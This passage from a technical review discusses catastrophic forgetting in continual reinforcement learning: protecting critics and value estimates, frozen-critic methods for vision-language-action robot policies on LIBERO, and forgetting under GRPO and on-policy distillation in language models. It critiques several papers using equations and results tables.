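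In the failed runs, the overall size of the Q-values jumped whenever the task changed, but with all three modifications it moved smoothly. Immediate regularisation may therefore work partly by stabilising ordinary learning, since it improved performance on the first task, before there was anything to forget. DoubleDQN, which only corrects a tendency to overestimate values and has no protection against forgetting, also scored 0.89 on that task, so much of the gain there, from 0.69 to 0.94, may have little to do with forgetting. The fifth task is better evidence for the penalty, since DoubleDQN reached only 0.60 and the full method reached 0.87.

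In two other games, Flappy Bird and Catcher, the tasks differ only in gap size or the speed of a falling object. The basic penalty worked well on Catcher, where the full method was only slightly better. Refreshing the samples mattered more in these games than in Room. Versions that collected samples continuously but never refreshed them did worse than the basic penalty.

The paper lists several limits. All the sequences had a fixed order and consisted only of variations on one game. Refreshing requires task labels and usually has to be done often. The researchers didn't test critics that work alongside an actor, or other ways of using the stored samples, such as distillation. The lack of a test of distillation matters because Rusu and colleagues found that copying Q-values with a squared error worked less well than matching softmax probabilities. The results show that protecting the values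 is better than leaving a DQN unprotected, but not that it is better than protecting the choice of actions.

### Continuing to train the old values

An agent can keep learning old values from stored data instead of holding them in place. In *Continual World*, an agent that kept every old transition and trained both networks on them ended with an average success rate of only 0.12 over 20 tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues suspected that the old data restricted the critic much as a penalty does. In *Replay-enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhang, Shen and colleagues found a more specific cause.

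With full replay, agents trained on the 100 pairs of robot tasks averaged a final success of 0.87 on the first task but only 0.44 on the second. On 31 pairs, the agent never succeeded at the second task. One of the failing pairs was also tested with a separate actor for each task, a separate critic for each task, or both. Separate actors made no difference, but separate critics raised success on the second task from 0.00 to 0.93.

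Zhang and colleagues blame the scale of the rewards. In their example of a failed pair, the critic's average estimate rose to on the order of 100,000 during the first task, while a new task starts with small rewards. Squared error then gives far more weight to the larger values, as it does when one student copies several Atari players, so training concentrates on the old task.

Their method, RECALL, has a separate output layer for each task and puts all the targets on a common scale:

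$$\tilde{Q} = \frac{Q_{\text{target}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of that task's targets. Whenever these change, the algorithm adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same. For example, a normalised output of 1 stands for a value of 60 when $\mu$ is 50 and $\sigma$ is 10. If $\mu$ moves to 60 and $\sigma$ to 20, the adjusted output is 0, which still stands for 60.

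RECALL also distils the old policy on the stored states, using reverse KL, but it doesn't clone old values. The critic keeps updating its value estimates by bootstrapping from stored transitions, so they can follow changes in the policy, but the agent can't check them against new experience. Distillation keeps the policy close to actions that the stored data covers, where the critic's estimates are more reliable.

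On the 100 pairs, average success rose to 0.91 on the first task and 0.85 on the second. In a test on eight sequences of six tasks each, normalisation contributed more than distillation. Distillation without normalisation helped on some sequences and hurt on others, but adding distillation to normalisation helped on all eight.

On the 20-task sequence, RECALL scored 0.90, compared with 0.09 for plain replay and 0.82 for ClonEx, which clones only the actor. The advantage over ClonEx is less certain than it looks because the 2022 paper that introduced ClonEx reported 0.87 for the same sequence, and RECALL's critic had extra layers for each task and far more stored data. Still, the results show that one critic can keep learning the values of many tasks without preventing the agent from learning new ones.

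### Copying both into a fresh network

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) introduces ITER, a method that distils both the policy and the value function. Its purpose is to help agents do better in situations they did not see in training, rather than to reduce forgetting. The researchers suspected that the changing data of early training leaves lasting flaws in a network's internal features. To test this, they trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data during the first 1,000, for example by giving some images wrong labels. By the end, the classifiers did almost as well as usual on the training images but clearly worse on new ones.

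ITER therefore replaces the agent's network from time to time. A randomly initialized student learns to match the current network's action probabilities (using forward KL) and state values (using a squared error), while also training on the usual reinforcement learning losses. The weights of the two distillation losses start at 1 and 0.5 and fall to zero, after which the student takes over. The method improved performance on randomly generated mazes and on a set of games with separate test levels.

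Copying values is much safer here than in a long sequence of tasks. The teacher is the current network, the task is the same, and the copying soon stops, so the student isn't tied to old estimates. Copying values also means the student's critic doesn't have to start from nothing when training continues. But Igl and colleagues did not report a version that distils only the policy, so, as with CLEAR, we can't tell how much copying the values contributed. Their results concern generalisation and do not show whether copying the policy or the values protects an earlier task.

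### Why do the results differ?

One reason is that a DQN chooses actions using its values, while the robot-arm agent uses a separate actor. Once that actor is well protected, a penalty on the critic can do little more to reduce forgetting. This explains why value cloning didn't help on the robot-arm tasks, but not why strong penalties did so much damage.

Lost plasticity probably explains part of the damage. The test with frozen layers shows that a critic has to change a lot to learn a new robot task, and strongly penalizing changes to its weights has a similar effect to freezing them. A critic that can't learn the new task's values gives the actor poor guidance, so the actor doesn't learn the task either.

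The scale of the values may explain more of it. Value cloning used a squared error on Q-values that can be very large in these robot tasks, whereas average returns in Room were below 1. This explanation is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that normalisation largely fixed a similar failure in replay. However, neither they nor Wołczyk and colleagues tested value cloning with normalised values.

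Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping makes a critic very sensitive to any bias that a penalty introduces, but this explanation is also untested. Suppose a penalty on old states, acting through shared weights, keeps every estimate for the new task 0.01 below its target. Each target includes the next state's estimate, which is also too low, so the errors add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An actor trained to match fixed probabilities has no such feedback. But a DQN also bootstraps and did well with a penalty, so bootstrapping can't explain the whole difference.

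Task similarity may also matter. In Room, Flappy Bird and Catcher, a value saved on one task is often a reasonable guess on the next, so a penalty towards old values can help learning. The robot-arm tasks involve different objects and goals. Kessler and colleagues also found no benefit from distilling old Q-values when the tasks had conflicting goals. No experiment here varies task similarity while keeping the type of agent the same.

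Finally, the DQN agents returned to every task three times, while the robot arm in the penalty tests never returned to one. CLEAR's agents did return to old tasks, but its experiments don't separate the effect of value cloning from that of policy cloning. A fair test for an actor-critic agent would use policy cloning in every run, add value cloning on a normalised scale in half of them, and return to the old tasks with their original output layers. If saved values help such an agent, it should adapt faster when a familiar task has changed slightly, or avoid the early loss of skill when training resumes.

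## Can a frozen critic protect a robot's old skills?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the top drawer", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a large model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations, as Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model on one task after another, but training on new tasks can make it forget earlier ones.

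The instruction works much like a task label. It lets a critic give the same scene two different values, so the value function becomes $V(s,g)$, where $g$ is the instruction.

In CRL-VLA (February 2026), Zeng and colleagues say that work on distillation typically neglects value drift when tasks are non-stationary and come with instructions. Their method adds a frozen copy of part of the old critic to ordinary policy distillation.

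### Is the charge fair?

Zeng and colleagues cite both *Policy Distillation* and *Progress & Compress*, but the charge of neglecting value drift fits *Progress & Compress* much better. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu and colleagues tried copying values, but this worked less well than copying softmax probabilities. Their students learned from a fixed set of games and did not go on to learn new ones by reinforcement learning, so there was little drift to address. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz and colleagues' agent keeps learning new tasks, and its lasting memory contains only action probabilities. They did not examine what happened to the old value estimates.

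CLEAR is a counterexample, since it copies saved values as well as action probabilities. CRL-VLA cites both CLEAR and *Continual World*, in which Wołczyk and colleagues tested penalties on the critic and argued for letting it forget. So several researchers had considered protecting the critic, and some had given reasons not to.

The charge is therefore partly fair, because most distillation methods leave the critic unprotected and none of these four papers trained robots to follow written instructions. But it is too broad if it means that researchers had overlooked the critic. A better criticism is that they rarely measured how far its estimates drift over a sequence of tasks. CRL-VLA doesn't report this drift either, only success rates and transfer.

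### A frozen head on shared layers

CRL-VLA uses one large network to turn the images and the instruction into a set of features. Three smaller networks, called heads, read these features. One outputs actions, and the other two estimate values. When a new task begins, the algorithm does the following:

1. It copies the critic head from the previous task and freezes the copy.
2. It starts a fresh critic head, which learns from the returns the robot collects on the new task.
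3. It keeps states and instructions from earlier training, together with the old value estimates and the old policy's outputs.
4. It trains the shared layers, the action head and the new critic head on a loss with four parts.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{KL}} + \beta_V L_{\text{frozen}} + \eta L_{\text{return}}$$

$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss on the new task, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is policy distillation on the stored states, with forward KL. $L_{\text{return}}$ is the squared error between the new head's estimates and the returns. The remaining term protects the old values:

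$$L_{\text{frozen}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim B}\left[\big(V_{\text{frozen}}(s,g) - V_{\text{saved}}(s,g)\big)^2\right]$$

To compute $V_{\text{frozen}}$, the algorithm runs a stored state through the current shared layers and then through the frozen head. If the shared layers have not changed since the copy was made, the output equals the saved value and the penalty is zero. If training on the block changes the features for a drawer state, the frozen head's estimate may move from 0.90 to 0.60, and the penalty pushes the shared layers back toward features that give 0.90. A second version does the same with Q-values, using the stored actions.

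The method as described has a problem with sequences of three or more tasks. Each new critic head starts from scratch and learns only from the current task's returns. When the third task begins, the algorithm freezes the second task's head, which never learned the values of first-task states, so keeping its outputs fixed on those states would not preserve correct values. The algorithm could avoid this by keeping one frozen head per task, but the paper describes only a single frozen head, which the algorithm replaces at each new task.

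The policy term is also ambiguous. It is a KL divergence in the main text but a squared error on the actions in the appendix. The difference could matter, because CIDER kept its first skill with KL but mostly lost it with squared error.

Two critics can also divide the work without either being frozen. In *Resolving the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Reinforcement Learning via Complementary Continual Critics*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) train one critic to adapt quickly and use EWC to make the other more stable. The stable critic can still change, which could help if the old task itself has changed. Their agents learn from images but are not VLAs.

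### Does a better critic reduce the bound on forgetting?

Zeng and colleagues justify the frozen head with their bound on forgetting, which grows with $M$, the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action under the old policy. Their Corollary 4.1 is meant to show that an accurate critic keeps $M$ under control:

$$M \le R_{\max} + (1+\gamma)\,V_{\max} + (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $V_{\max}$ is the largest old value, and $\varepsilon$ is the critic's largest error on old values.

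The argument confuses two kinds of advantage. The $M$ in the bound on forgetting depends on the old policy and the old task. If pulling the drawer handle is truly 0.10 better than the policy's average, it remains 0.10 better whether the critic values it at 0.90 or at −5. The corollary limits the advantage calculated from the critic's estimates, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Improving the critic changes this calculated advantage but not the true one.

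Even for calculated advantages, the corollary gives only a loose limit. With a largest reward of 1, a largest value of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1 + 1.99 = 2.99 for a critic without any error. If the return always lies between 0 and 1, no true advantage can exceed 1 in either direction, so the limit is about three times too high before any drift. An error of 0.60 raises it to 4.18. Small calculated advantages also don't show that a critic is good, because a critic that outputs 0 in every state never produces one above 1, although its estimates are useless.

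#### What the penalty may protect instead

The frozen head could still reduce forgetting by preserving the features that the actor uses. Suppose the shared layers produce two features, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, for a drawer state. The frozen head computes the value as $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 = 0.90$. The action head scores pulling at $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$ and pushing at 0, so the robot pulls with probability 0.73.

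If training on the block lowers $x_1$ to 0.5, the value estimate falls to 0.60 and the probability of pulling falls to 0.50. The penalty pushes $x_1$ back up, which also helps restore the action. But if training also raises $x_2$ to 2, the value estimate returns to 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, so the penalty is zero even though the probability of pulling has fallen to 0.27.

Many different sets of features can produce the same value, because a value is a single number. A penalty on several thousand varied states would rule out many of these sets, but it would still protect the actor only indirectly, since no part of the loss uses the frozen head to train the actor toward old actions with high values. Policy distillation on the same states would respond to both changes in the example, because it measures the actions directly.

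### Results on LIBERO

LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions. Zeng and colleagues started from OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, and compared their method with four others on three sequences:

- Bowl: three stages with one instruction each. The robot has to move a black bowl onto a plate from the centre of the table, then from beside a small dish, then from the top of a cookie box.
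- Groceries, six items: two stages with three instructions each, such as putting the milk in a basket.
- Groceries, four items: two stages with two instructions each.

These are the average success rates over all instructions at the end of training:

| Method | Bowl | Six items | Four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| All tasks at once | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
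| Replay | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| CRL-VLA, frozen V | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| CRL-VLA, frozen Q | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

On the bowl tasks, the Q version was almost perfect. The V version did no better than Learning without Forgetting, which stores no old data. Both lost an average of 0.50 on the two earlier tasks, the same average as keeping one task and completely losing the other.

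The score of 0.00 for plain sequential training is hard to interpret because the average includes the third task, which the model had just trained on. Forgetting can't explain a failure on that task, so training itself must have broken down. The gap between 0.00 and 0.98 therefore exaggerates how much forgetting the method prevented.

With six grocery items, the V version came first. But plain sequential training had a backward transfer of +0.07, meaning that success on the first three items rose slightly while the robot learned the other three, so there was no net forgetting for a frozen critic to prevent. The V version had a backward transfer of +0.17, so its advantage may come from better learning. Researchers usually treat training on everything at once as an upper limit, but here it came last at 0.49, which suggests that some of the models needed more training.

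The four-item test supports the method least. The V version's lead over plain training shrank to 0.03, and it forgot more, with a backward transfer of −0.10 compared with 0.00 for plain training. The Q version lost 0.45 on the earlier items and finished last.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Q version does worse with several instructions per stage because similar scenes then call for different actions, and its penalty ties the network to the values of particular old actions. This is plausible, but their ablations fit it poorly. In those tests, on a fourth sequence of three stages with two instructions each, the Q version reached 0.99 at its best setting and the V version reached 0.95.

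#### What the ablations leave open

The ablations vary the weight of each part of the loss. With frozen-critic penalty weights from 0.00001 to 0.1, success stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 for the V version and between 0.93 and 0.98 for the Q version, with no steady trend. If the penalty mattered a great deal, changing its weight ten-thousandfold would probably have had more effect. The tables do not include a weight of zero, which would be the most useful comparison.

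With the policy distillation weight set to zero, success was 0.91 and backward transfer was −0.03, so there was little forgetting on this sequence to begin with. The weight on training the new critic had a somewhat clearer effect. In the V version, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 reduced success from 0.95 to 0.85, which suggests that the robot benefits from a good critic for its current task.

Another ablation switches the "goal-conditioned value" network on and off. With it, success was 0.31 and forgetting was 0.02. Without it, success was 0.29 and forgetting was 0.06. According to the paper's discussion, this tests whether the critic should receive the instruction, which is a separate question from whether part of the critic should stay frozen. The paper doesn't explain why both success rates are so far below the 0.9 or more that the other ablations reached on the same sequence.

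The listed training settings give policy distillation a weight of only 0.000001. At that weight, a divergence of 10 nats adds 0.00001 to the loss, so the term would have almost no influence. If the main experiments used this setting, any protection came mostly from the value penalty. Confirming this would require training with each penalty alone and with neither on the sequences where forgetting was severe.

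The results are also hard to judge because the tables have no error bars and the description of the experiments omits the number of seeds and the size of the store of old data. The best method changes from one sequence to the next, which could easily happen by chance with few runs. And the robot never resumed training on an old task, which is when it would most need its old value estimates.

### Do these models forget without protection?

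A month after CRL-VLA, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) reported in *Simple Recipe Works* that plain sequential reinforcement learning causes almost no forgetting in VLAs. They also used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, but trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. GRPO has no critic, so there were no value estimates to drift or protect.

Like Zeng and colleagues, they trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

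$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ is 4,096 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 4,096, so training changes only about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

Hu and colleagues compared plain training with six methods for limiting forgetting. The table shows three of these, together with plain training and training on all tasks at once. Success is the final average, and forgetting is the average drop on earlier tasks after the model learned them, both in percentage points and averaged over three seeds:

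| Method | Spatial: success | Forgetting | Object: success | Forgetting | Long tasks: success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 81.2 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 82.6 | 0.1 | 86.6 | 0.8 |
| Expert replay | 80.2 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 88.8 | −0.2 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| All tasks at once | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | – | 90.5 | – |

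Plain training had the highest success of any sequential method on all three sets. Of the alternatives, Dark Experience Replay is the closest to policy distillation, because it trains the network to match outputs saved on old data. It reduced success by 2 to 8 points without reducing forgetting on the spatial tasks. Plain training forgot so little that protecting old skills could bring hardly any benefit, so this result doesn't mean that Dark Experience Replay failed to protect them. Its restrictions still slowed new learning.

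The result held when the researchers changed the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting place and the order of the tasks, with forgetting below 2 points each time. It also held for two other VLAs on two other benchmarks, though the evidence from one of them, Pi-0, is weak because its final success rate was only 29.5%. A sequence of 30 tasks also caused little forgetting.

#### Why was there so little forgetting?

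Hu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time on the spatial tasks:

| Training | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Network with 12 million parameters | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| All weights trainable, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

Each change severely hurt performance. The small network's forgetting score looks modest only because the network had little skill left to lose. It succeeded about 67% of the time on these tasks before sequential training, but training on the early tasks destroyed much of its ability on the later ones before it reached them.

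To explain the effect of size, Hu and colleagues used the Fisher information, the same measure of a weight's importance that EWC uses. They averaged it over the network's weights, counting each weight in proportion to the square of its gradient on the new task:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

A high $E$ means the new task mostly pushes on weights that mattered for the old skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, $E$ was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. This fits the idea that a large network can learn new tasks with less disruption to old ones, although the two networks also differ in design and pretraining.

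LoRA's benefit doesn't seem to depend on a very low rank. At rank 512, forgetting was still only 0.6 points, even though the learned changes had about as many independent directions as those from training all the weights. Hu and colleagues emphasise that LoRA spreads the changes more evenly across layers. But the changes were also about a tenth as large, measured by the nuclear norm. Their small size may be the simpler explanation for the low forgetting, and a lower learning rate might achieve some of the same effect without LoRA.

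#### Reconciling the two papers

Plain training ended at 0.00 on CRL-VLA's bowl tasks and at 81.2% on Hu and colleagues' spatial tasks, although both teams used the same model and LoRA rank. The critic may be one reason. In CRL-VLA, the new critic head also trains the layers it shares with the actor, so large or noisy value errors could damage the policy. GRPO avoids this because it has no critic. But plain PPO training didn't cause forgetting on the grocery tasks, so a critic isn't always harmful. Comparing PPO and GRPO with the same tasks, learning rate and amount of training would help separate the causes.

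Large models also forget under some training methods. Luo and colleagues found clear forgetting after reinforcement learning on a sequence of visual reasoning datasets, though their models answered questions and did not control robots. Forgetting is worse with imitation learning. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report severe forgetting from plain sequential training on real robots. According to *The CL triangle* (2026), a blog post comparing their paper with those of Hu and Liu, the average score for a single arm fell from 86.9 to 31.4 out of 100 over five tasks.

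Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of such losses in LIBERO. *DRAP* (2026) cites results for OpenVLA-OFT in which four separate policies, one for each group of tasks, averaged 97.1%, while a single policy trained on all four groups together reached 96.8%. One network can evidently hold all the skills. Yet *DRAP* also reports that when a single policy was trained on three of the groups in turn, without replay, its performance on the earlier groups dropped substantially.

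Replaying a little old data prevents much of this forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that replay worked surprisingly well on pretrained VLAs, sometimes preventing all forgetting even with a small store of old data. Smaller models trained from scratch forgot more in their tests. *The CL triangle* adds that one of their pretrained models regained its best performance on an apparently lost task in less than a tenth of the original training steps. That model learned by imitation and recovered without a critic.

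A frozen policy can help when replay is not enough. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that after limited replay, an old instruction could trigger a goal the robot had learned later, so it might push the block when told to "open the drawer". Their method freezes the previous policy when a new task begins, gives it old instructions together with images from the current task, and trains the student to match its responses. The new images are useful for this because the student can learn one response to "open the drawer" and another to "push the block" in the same scene. With the same amount of stored expert data, the method led to more success and less forgetting than replay alone across several VLAs and three groups of LIBERO tasks.

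## What changes for language models trained without a critic?

GRPO, which Hu and colleagues used to train robots without a critic, was developed for language models. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token. The reward often comes only at the end of the answer, for example 1 if the solution to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. Without a critic, there is no learned value estimate that can drift, but the policy can still forget and a frozen teacher can be out of date.

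### Comparing answers instead of estimating values

GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

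The group's mean reward replaces the critic's estimate for the prompt. It always comes from the current policy and the current task, so when the model returns to an old kind of problem, the first group of answers already provides a usable baseline. The drawbacks are that the model has to write many answers to each prompt and that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

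A change of task can still distort the scale of the advantages. Late in a task, most answers are correct and the rewards vary little, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the advantages large. In a group of 16 answers, a single wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87, but if eight are wrong, each gets −1. When a new task begins and the rewards vary more, the advantages shrink at the point when fast learning would help. Lou and colleagues therefore divide by a running average of the standard deviation, which carries over from one task to the next.

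For language models, some developers still use PPO, which normally trains a critic. That critic's value estimates can drift, as they can for a robot.

### A signal for every token

On-policy distillation uses a teacher in place of the reward. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, keeps the GRPO loss but replaces the advantage of each token $y_t$ with

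$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. The average over the student's own tokens is the reverse KL with a minus sign, so training reduces the reverse KL.

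A 1,000-token answer supplies 1,000 signals instead of one reward. GLM-5's training therefore needed only one answer per prompt at this stage, compared with 32 during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

Language models can also revisit old tasks much more easily than the drawer robot can. For a maths task, the old environment is little more than a list of prompts, which the developer can keep and have the student answer again after later training. The teacher, which has already learned the task, then scores the states the student now reaches.

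The student may not need to write its own training text. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared on-policy distillation with well-tuned methods that train on fixed text. On a mixture of maths, instruction following and database queries, all of them gave Qwen3-8B between 96.9% and 98.2% of its teachers' gains. Across several models, on-policy distillation had no consistent advantage on the tasks being taught.

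A teacher's origin can matter more than its strength. *MOPD* (2026) distils several specialised teachers into one student. With teachers that had started from the same model as the student, the normalised score was 0.937. Replacing the maths teacher with a stronger model of different origin reduced the score to 0.600. An earlier checkpoint of the student, a saved copy of its weights, shares the student's origin.

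### Recovering skills from earlier checkpoints

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and a later stage can damage what an earlier one taught. GLM-5's training ends with a distillation stage to repair that damage. The final checkpoints of the earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts from its own training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) instead puts distillation in the middle, after reinforcement learning on instruction following and several other domains. Four more stages follow, on human preferences, long documents, competitive coding and software engineering, so the distillation can't repair any damage they do.

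The clearest figures come from smaller projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages. A later stage of training, which used another model as a judge, improved its knowledge, coding and reasoning but lowered its scores on six benchmarks. Distillation from the checkpoint before this stage recovered 81% of the drop. The 29,988 prompts used for distillation contained only maths and multiple-choice questions, yet the model also regained much of its ability to extract answers from a passage. Distillation also changed some behaviour that needed no repair.

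*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), which seems to study the same family of models, follows one of these losses in detail, in the skill of answering questions about a passage. It scores the answers by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answer. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) cites a second case, an experiment in which Qwen3-8B became worse at following instructions after training on internal documents.

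| Skill | Original score | After later training | After distillation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 50.4 | 17.7 | 47.1 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 85 | 79 | 83 | 67% |

A model can also lose skills during a single training run. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), earlier checkpoints solved many tasks that the selected checkpoint failed, even when their overall accuracy was lower. The method uses these earlier checkpoints as teachers only on problems where they do better, and only on the student's failed attempts. It outperformed GRPO in all five domains tested, but it did not recover all the lost skills, and performance on some tasks got worse.

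#### Is it necessary to keep every checkpoint?

Qiu compared two ways of protecting a student with 1.5 billion parameters as it learned logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following from five experts in turn. One way is to save a checkpoint after every stage and distil from all of them at the end. The other is to keep only the previous student, which teaches the old prompts during each new stage, much as CIDER's frozen actor does. The table shows the gain in average score over 14 benchmarks, relative to distilling the experts in turn without protection:

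| Training | Models kept from earlier | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, old domains share a fixed total | Previous student | 3.8 |
| Replay, fixed amount for each old domain | Previous student | 5.8 |
| Recovery stage at the end | All checkpoints | 5.9 |
| All domains at once | All experts | 6.2 |

Differences below about 0.5 points are within the noise, so keeping one old model worked as well as keeping them all. Errors could have accumulated from copying a copy at each stage, but this did little visible harm over five stages. The version with a fixed amount of training used seven steps for each old domain in each stage, or 7 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 70 steps in total. That total grows roughly with the square of the number of stages, so 20 stages would need 1,330 steps. This version also scored lower on the newest domain than the version with a shared total.

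Merging the weights of all five experts at the end, without any further training, scored more than 3 points higher than every trained version. Qiu points out that the conditions were ideal for merging, since every expert came from the same student and differed from it by at most 0.5% in the size of its weights. Merging the experts one stage at a time instead produced a model that responded safely to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

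### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning protects old skills even without a teacher. The model learns from its own answers, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more common. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, can move it much further from its original behavior.

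Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, gives correct answer A 40% of the time and gives correct answer B 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, the model will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. If supervised training uses only B, the model will always give B. Both trained models are always correct, but the reverse KL from the original model is ln 2 = 0.69 nats for the first and ln 10 = 2.30 nats for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one.

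One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA-7B on picking up a can. It then tested the language model on six general benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. GRPO improved the new skill with hardly any change to the old ones, while supervised fine-tuning consistently caused substantial forgetting as it improved the new skill. The comparison covered dozens of settings, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky learning rate.

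The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted how much the model forgot. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that closeness to the original model matters more than the algorithm.

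The model seems to stay close to its starting point because its training data is on-policy. An algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from old data, so their explanation may not apply to robot arms that learn from a replay buffer.

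#### Forgetting over five tasks

Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does forget when tasks follow one another. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models did poorly at first, because a model may already know the material in older ones. These are the average accuracies for the model with 4 billion parameters:

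| Method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a later variant | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GRPO's fall is about half that of supervised fine-tuning, and the ratio is similar for the models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In both papers, then, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But the loss can still be large. With GRPO, accuracy on navigation fell from 46.1% to 15.3%, and the average score on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on only one new task at a time, which may be why they saw so little forgetting.

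The penalty in GRPO measures the KL between the new and old policies on prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue for measuring it on old prompts and old prefixes (the old policy's partly written answers), because their bound on the loss of return depends on the KL there. For instance, a model training on chart questions could answer them almost as before while its answers on an earlier navigation task change completely. KL on the current task is a good substitute only if the old and new tasks are similar.

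They conclude that the usual KL penalty doesn't prevent forgetting, but their results are more mixed. The penalty reduced the fall from 10.9 points to 6.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 for the 2-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also learned much less with the penalty, so its final accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 44.3% without it. This looks like an ordinary trade of plasticity for stability. The results don't test the explanation in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit KL penalty.

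CPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, needs neither a teacher nor old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. It resembles EWC, but it judges a weight's importance by how far the weight moved, which takes little compute. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as GSPO alone, so the choice of weights matters.

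### Putting retention into the reward

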